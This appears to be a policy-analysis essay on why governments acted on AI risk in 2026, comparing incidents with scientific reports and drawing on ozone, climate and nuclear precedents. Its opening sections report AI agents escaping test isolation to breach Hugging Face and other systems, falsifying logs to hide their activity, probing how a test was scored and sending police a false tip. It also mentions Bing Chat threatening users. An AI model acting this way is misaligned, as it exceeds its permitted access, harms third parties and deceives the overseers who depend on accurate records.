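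A break-in probably prompted governments to act when they did, within eleven weeks, after two years of scientific reports had not. But some of what they did after July had begun earlier, and experts had been discussing several of the measures for years.

### The break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, and meant to keep them isolated. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents got into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

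At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

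These incidents fit Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event only loosely. The public and policymakers learned of them gradually, as details came out over several months, often from the companies responsible. The incidents also recurred every few weeks, so they were no longer rare. But by October governments had seen a series of similar incidents, which is more likely to make them act than a single one.

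### What governments did next

In early September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. No other government action that autumn was so directly linked to a single incident. By late November Congress had still not regulated the developers, which frustrated some members.

On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio had helped lead the work on both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, but *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* mentioned neither. He began with the agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating, and said many independent experts had validated those accounts. He then asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. Neither report recommends such specific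 policies, so he had a good reason to leave the reports out. He may also have thought that diplomats would respond better to events.

The same week, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials had just held a first round of talks on AI as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. On 25 September the White House announced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named two of the risks behind the channel before the summit: uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The first describes the July breach well. The White House text did not specify which incidents would count or which agencies would run the channel.

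Four days later Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it belongs at level 3 on the scale of policy effect. Trump presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Engadget wrote that the force seemed more focused on American leadership than on regulation.

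The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable if agents they send into cybersecurity tests hack someone. The FTC was applying existing law, not making a new binding rule, and it does not appear to have announced any outcome by early December.

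### Did the November talks take place?

Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 18–19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, but no written statement from the summit included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

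The leaders therefore discussed AI in November, but the scheduled round of the dialogue was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November, though no public report appears to confirm that it took place. Relations had also worsened by then. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that American agencies warned companies on 30 November about the growing risks of doing business in China, and that Beijing accused them of "malicious smearing" the next day. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

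### What had started before July

Officials do not seem to have publicly cited a scientific report as their reason for any of these steps. But their stated reasons are incomplete, because most of the steps had earlier origins.

| Action | Main reason given in public | Earlier roots |
|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry | The Hugging Face breach | None found |
| Security Council briefing | Bengio cited the incidents | The Council had debated AI in September 2025 |
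| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks | American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 |
| White House accord | Companies should police themselves | Sixteen companies made safety promises at Seoul in May 2024 |
| FTC demands | Possible harm to consumers | The investigation reportedly predates OpenAI's disclosure |
| US-China understanding on military AI | People should stay in charge of major operations | Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons decisions |

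Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack can't have started the investigation, though it very likely gave the FTC more to ask about. Engadget also links the FTC's demands to a lawsuit that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October over the safety and mental health of young ChatGPT users. They could have brought that suit even if no AI agents had gone rogue.

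Diplomacy could also explain the US-China agreement, without the incidents or the science. The two countries had been improving relations for months, and a state visit is easier to call a success if it ends with announcements. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more room to approve talks on AI (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Negotiators were already looking for things to agree on, and the incidents gave them an obvious subject.

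### Kingdon's policy windows

The reports may still have mattered, and Kingdon's theory explains how. He called problems, solutions and politics three "streams" because they run largely independently. Specialists therefore draft proposals before anyone in power wants them, and drop those that look unworkable or unacceptable to voters.

A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change makes officials willing to act, and it usually closes soon afterwards. There is seldom time to work out a new proposal, so the people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to attach one they already have to the current problem.

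Kingdon also distinguished the agenda, the set of subjects officials are paying attention to, from the alternatives they choose among. He thought politicians mostly set the agenda and specialists mostly shape the alternatives. If this applies to the AI reports, they should have had little effect on when governments acted in 2026, but a noticeable effect on which measures governments chose. The opposing view is that governments would have chosen much the same measures without the reports.

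The political stream was favourable in the autumn of 2026. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Midterm voters from both parties had also opposed unlimited data-centre construction.

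Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, used Kingdon's term in a 2 October post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which said that the "policy window" had opened and the remaining question was how to act. The post proposed that the Chinese and US governments first agree on which risks count as major and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one.

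### Weighing the two views

The strongest evidence that the incidents moved governments more than the reports is that governments had the UN panel's warning in both July and September, but gave loss of control much more attention in September, after the break-ins. The comparison is imperfect, because most of the governments in Geneva had no advanced AI companies to worry about, while the September agreement involved only the two countries that lead in AI. But the United States had kept its distance from both scientific efforts, so their findings are unlikely to have suddenly persuaded it.

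The incidents also changed the minds of people who already knew the research. Bengio told CBS News in November that he now expects things to go wrong sooner than he did before the Hugging Face breach (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). Few people had studied the evidence more closely, so he must have learned something from the breach that he had not learned from the reports. Incidents are evidence as well as a source of alarm, so a government that responds to one isn't necessarily ignoring science. Future assessments will have to take them into account.

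The evidence that the reports supplied the measures is weaker. Incident reporting, outside audits and tests before release were all available in July, as Kingdon's theory would predict. But the international reports described such measures and did not invent them. California legislators had proposed audits in 2024, and companies were already letting government institutes test their models.

A hotline is an even older idea. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so two nuclear powers had little need of a report on AI to think of another. The best scientific precedent is probably from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants met in Venice and recommended international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. Their recommendation may have made the idea familiar to advisers on both sides, but no public document shows that it reached the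 negotiators.

The measures also have too little detail so far for anyone to trace the reports' influence. If the reports mainly influence details, that influence can't appear in guardrails that nobody has written down or in a channel with no definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would also need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. Scientists could contribute much more at that stage than they did in September.

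Several kinds of evidence could then help to decide between the two views:

- If the channel's definition of loss of control closely follows the International AI Safety Report, the report probably helped to shape it. A definition adapted from older agreements on cyberattacks or nuclear accidents would suggest that it did not.
- Briefing papers from before July would show whether officials already had proposals based on the reports, and drafts from September would show whether they used them.
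- Lists of negotiators and their advisers would show whether people who worked on the reports took part. Any direct influence of this kind may be easier to find on the Chinese side, since the United States stayed off the 2026 edition's advisory panel.
- Governments that suffered similar incidents but differed in how closely they had followed the reports would make a useful comparison, if they then chose different measures.

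### Executives who want a slowdown

Company leaders were a third influence. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Some employees went further than their bosses, including an Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone.

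These appeals draw on both scientific consensus and accidents, but are neither. The executives know more than almost anyone about what their systems can do, and the incidents at their own companies gave them a reason to speak. They also have commercial interests. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can advertise it, and established companies can afford audits more easily than new rivals. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but that the dangers were real. He rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race, and said they could slow down if they chose.

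In Kingdon's terms the executives were policy entrepreneurs, and unlike most scientists they could take their proposals straight to the president. The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and its external auditor resembles the outside evaluators he proposed. No scientific report matches the accord as closely in time and content, although proposals for outside audits had been around for years. The executives did not get the slowdown they wanted. Trump accepted the part of their advice that required no law but left the pace of development to the companies, and in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

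Executives' warnings also reached legislators. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A legislator who wants a ban will find Wang's essay easier to use than the International AI Safety Report, which treats loss of control more cautiously.

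## How far do the climate and nuclear precedents apply to AI?

The UN panel estimates that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters. Two governments could therefore largely decide what happens to the most advanced systems, whereas no two governments could control the world's emissions. AI compares badly on most of the other features that helped scientific advice in the past.

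| Feature | Earlier cases | AI | Effect on scientific advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Agreed units and long records | Few agreed measurements | Hinders |
| Pace | Problems that grew over decades | Abilities that change within months | Hinders |
| Evidence | Mostly public instruments, except in nuclear safety | Mostly company data | Hinders |
| Decisive states | Three for the 1963 test ban, dozens for climate | Two, for now | Helps, if they want the same thing |
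| Cost of restraint | Low for CFCs, high for fossil fuels | High for limits on the best models, low for reporting rules | Mostly hinders |
| Verification | Physical traces of tests and warheads | Chips leave traces, software hardly any | Hinders, less so for chips |

### Measuring a moving target

Climate scientists measure danger in agreed units, such as degrees of warming and tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI researchers have no such unit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties, most of which would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, so the loosest is ten thousand times the strictest.

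Computing is a rough stand-in for risk, but tests of what models can do are not yet reliable enough to replace it. Small changes in a test's wording can greatly change a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's point that the results are hard to interpret. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to help either, because making a weapon takes more than correct answers. Righetti prefers tests whose results could convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether novices do better with AI.

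AI safety is also a young field. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that one recent IPCC report had 234 authors, who drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. They also pointed out that climate science is an established discipline, which gives IPCC authors some protection from the governments that nominate them. Much more research on AI risks exists now, but more papers will not quickly create such a discipline.

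Immature science does not always prevent regulation. A rough scientific consensus was enough for governments to limit CFCs, because the expected benefits of cuts far exceeded the costs. Nobody has shown that the benefits of limiting AI would exceed the costs by as much, so governments are likely to want better evidence.

The pace of AI development makes these precedents harder to apply. The Montreal Protocol requires a review at least every four years. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or a hundredfold over four years. Part of the fall comes from better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed to reach that level, so a fixed computing threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. Some researchers want governments to revise thresholds every couple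 of months.

AI might speed up the assessments. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 climate scientists used an AI assistant to write a short assessment of the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. They spent less than 47 recorded hours on it over five weeks. All 13 were authors, and there was no separate group of reviewers. A tool like this could shorten the drafting, but it would not resolve disputes between governments that want different things, such as the one over the IPCC's timetable. An assessment of AI written this way would also rely on a product made by the companies being assessed.

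### Who holds the evidence?

British scientists found the ozone hole with their own instruments and did not need data from DuPont, which made CFCs. AI companies, by contrast, own much of the newest evidence about AI, including test results and records of how people use their models. Pouget and colleagues list this among the main reasons AI is harder to assess than earlier subjects.

Companies have reasons to keep such evidence private. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, which Microsoft announced in February 2023 and which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft worked on the problems but never published a report on their causes. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against letting engineers describe a product's dangers in emails, since an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. A company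 that follows this advice may have little written evidence to hand over.

The nearest precedent is Chernobyl, where experts relied on information from the Soviet government and later had to correct their account. AI assessors face a similar danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their systems' risks conservatively.

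Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect company data, then combine and anonymise it before publication. The workshop paper proposes a neutral centre where companies could quickly share information about risks. Either would help with data that companies are willing to share, but could not recover information that was never recorded.

### What would restraint cost?

The small number of leading countries in AI should make bargaining easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that gives the United States and China a special position. Its technical body would have to pass all its information to both countries, so that each could check compliance for itself.

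But the two countries may still want different things. The Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from preventing the bomb's spread. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. The incident channel of September 2026 may be a start, but it sets no limits. The advantage of having only two decisive states may not last, because falling costs will put powerful models within reach of many more countries and groups.

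Countries would also give up a lot by restraining AI. Ho and colleagues expect its geopolitical benefits to make governments reluctant to regulate it, and note that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. DuPont could replace CFCs with another chemical that did the same job, but the most capable AI model has no similar substitute, because much of its value lies in being better than a rival's.

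Some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, would be less burdensome. Governments may also accept a limit more readily if it leaves them another way to get most of what they want, although such a limit achieves less. The 1963 test ban, for example, allowed underground nuclear tests.

Ho and colleagues suggest ways to make joining an AI agreement more attractive. Members could get access to advanced AI or computing power, and could refuse to import AI from countries that fail to meet the standards. This resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. It would put pressure on countries that buy AI from abroad, but much less on the United States and China, which make their own.

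### What inspectors could count

Arms inspectors have often relied on physical differences between banned and permitted weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The paper argues that there is no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

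Computer chips are a more promising target for monitoring. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that advanced chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could track them somewhat as they track uranium. But chips aren't radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to find. And once a trained model leaks, others can use it without repeating the training that the controls were meant to detect. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. He thinks governments could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

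*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many of the ideal technical tools for verification are not yet feasible, but argues that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Governments would then face the political problem of agreeing on access. In the 1963 test-ban talks, negotiators could not agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.

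Verification methods can raise false alarms as well as miss violations. The seismologists of 1958, for example, had to worry about mistaking earthquakes for bombs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which adapts a framework used by the IAEA and checks its findings with 18 experts, therefore assesses both the effectiveness of each method and its false alarms. Its other criteria are confidentiality, security, cost and how soon a method could be ready. Confidentiality matters because a method that exposed a company's designs would probably fail politically, even if it worked perfectly.

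### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web, and reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The studies cover early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and treaties, and safety rules within a single country.

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" has drawn the heaviest criticism. Critics say that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and changes faster than an agency could respond, that private companies do most AI development, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Some add that the world united over the nuclear danger after Hiroshima but has not done so over AI. This exaggerates the unity of 1945, since Stalin started his crash programme to build a bomb in the same month that Hiroshima was bombed. Scholars tend to reject the term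 "arms race" for AI as a whole, because it has uses across the economy, but they accept that military AI could lead to an arms race.

The nuclear comparison was more useful as a source of warnings. Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past security at Los Alamos, and concludes that developers should not put off safety work until just before a breakthrough, counting on secrecy to keep rivals behind. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that sharing complex safety technology took close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. The studies of domestic safety rules were the most optimistic. Some propose requiring AI developers to show that their risks stay below a set level, as nuclear operators must.

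Hatz concludes that the analogy can be valuable even where the technologies differ, because it is useful to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to discredit, since both similarities and differences count in its favour. Her selection rules also favoured the analogy. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which would exclude any work that argued only that the comparison was useless.

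### Does asking for evidence delay action?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, who later co-led the California report, and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy. Casper and colleagues discuss this article alongside Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and an essay by Martin Casado, a technology investor. Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems.

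Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that a government that waits for it will mostly get the evidence that is easy to collect. For example, researchers can spot a chatbot's open insults to a group more easily than subtle prejudice in its choice of words. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

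They also think that industry can use calls for more evidence to stall, as tobacco companies did. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had company ties that it did not disclose. The article later gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

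Casper and colleagues propose separating rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a nutrition label requirement is the second. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of the second kind, such as registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one. California has since made several of the fifteen law through SB 53.

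The two camps are closer than this quarrel suggests. Bommasani and many of his co-authors have since recommended tests before release, more disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They also favour "if-then" rules, which state beforehand what evidence would trigger which response. Such rules let people who expect different evidence agree in advance on how to respond to it. The camps still disagree mainly about whether to impose bans and limits while the evidence is thin. If-then rules also work poorly when the company that the response would hurt controls the evidence.

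The history of ozone regulation supports each camp on different decisions. The American aerosol ban of 1978 was a real ban, and a strict standard of evidence would have delayed it because nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Casper and colleagues are also right that industry used doubt to resist controls, as DuPont did until March 1988.

But governments agreed to a complete phase-out only after scientists had identified CFCs as the main cause of the ozone hole. Governments demanded more evidence as the rules became more expensive. This fits Bommasani's position fairly well, since a cheap ban on spray cans is only a small commitment for a government.

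Ozone policy did not begin with rules that produce information either, since the aerosol bans came years before governments committed to joint research. Early measurement still helped. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote that predictions of damage led scientists to look for it. That was true of ozone loss in general, but nobody had predicted the hole. British scientists could recognise it because their records went back to 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs. This is a good reason to monitor AI widely now, including for harms that nobody expects.

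### Four ways to organise the advice

Ho and colleagues considered an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, modeled partly on the IPCC. Its findings would reach officials and seem fair to participating countries, which are two of the conditions for influence. But it would be slower and probably somewhat less independent. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus effectively, and thought AI's pace might call for lighter advisory panels.

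A consensus among governments could also understate the worst risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the IPCC as vulnerable to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates. Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* adds that experts agree most easily on expected outcomes they can quantify, so a consensus text may play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about those extreme outcomes.

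To avoid these trade-offs, Pouget and colleagues proposed a slow UN report that governments would help write and a fast independent report. The fast report could use company data and research that had not been peer reviewed. Together, the reports could be fair, sound and timely, but this would require running two bodies and keeping them from contradicting or delaying each other. The fast report also had no ideal host. National AI institutes had the expertise but represented few countries, the OECD had experience but did not include China, and the International Science Council was independent but got much of its money project by project.

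The UN instead created a panel that reports every year without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN report might dilute the content on AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The content has not been diluted so far, since the panel was blunter about loss of control than the International AI Safety Report. The concern about legitimacy looks more justified, though governments in Geneva had their own reasons to put computing power first. There are now two fairly fast reports, both with Bengio in a leading role, and no slow one that governments help to write. Governments have no duty to respond to either report, whereas Britain's climate law and the Montreal Protocol both created such a duty.

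Bommasani's paper proposes a consensus process run by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He argues that the International AI Safety Report summarises agreement where it exists, but that nobody is responsible for creating it. He suggests trying a standing working group, a special category for papers, and public debates with surveys before and after. These efforts could start with narrow questions that laws already depend on, such as which model tests to trust and where to set computing thresholds.

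This would do most for scientific credibility, because repeated surveys with a good response rate would show what the field thinks far better than a list of signatories can. But it would give up the direct route to officials, since no government would have asked for the answers. The conference also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks it can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review, but that may be optimistic when the subject is regulating its own sponsors. Some researchers will object that the field is too divided. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it.

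In the fourth design, technical experts from rival countries would build verification tools before any treaty exists, as the seismologists in Geneva did from 1976. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that rivals can cooperate on this while competing on AI itself, because they all gain from common tools. It cites a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions. The experiment supported a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The treaty entered into force in 1990, after the two governments agreed on stronger verification.

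Such work could make an agreement easier to reach, since one obstacle is the fear that the other side will cheat. It would also give governments a design ready to use when a crisis makes them willing to act. But the experts who do this work give up any say over whether to have limits at all, and the work can take a long time. The Geneva group started twenty years before the treaty that used its design. An AI group could start with something smaller, such as a trial in which each country lets the other's inspectors count the chips in one data centre.
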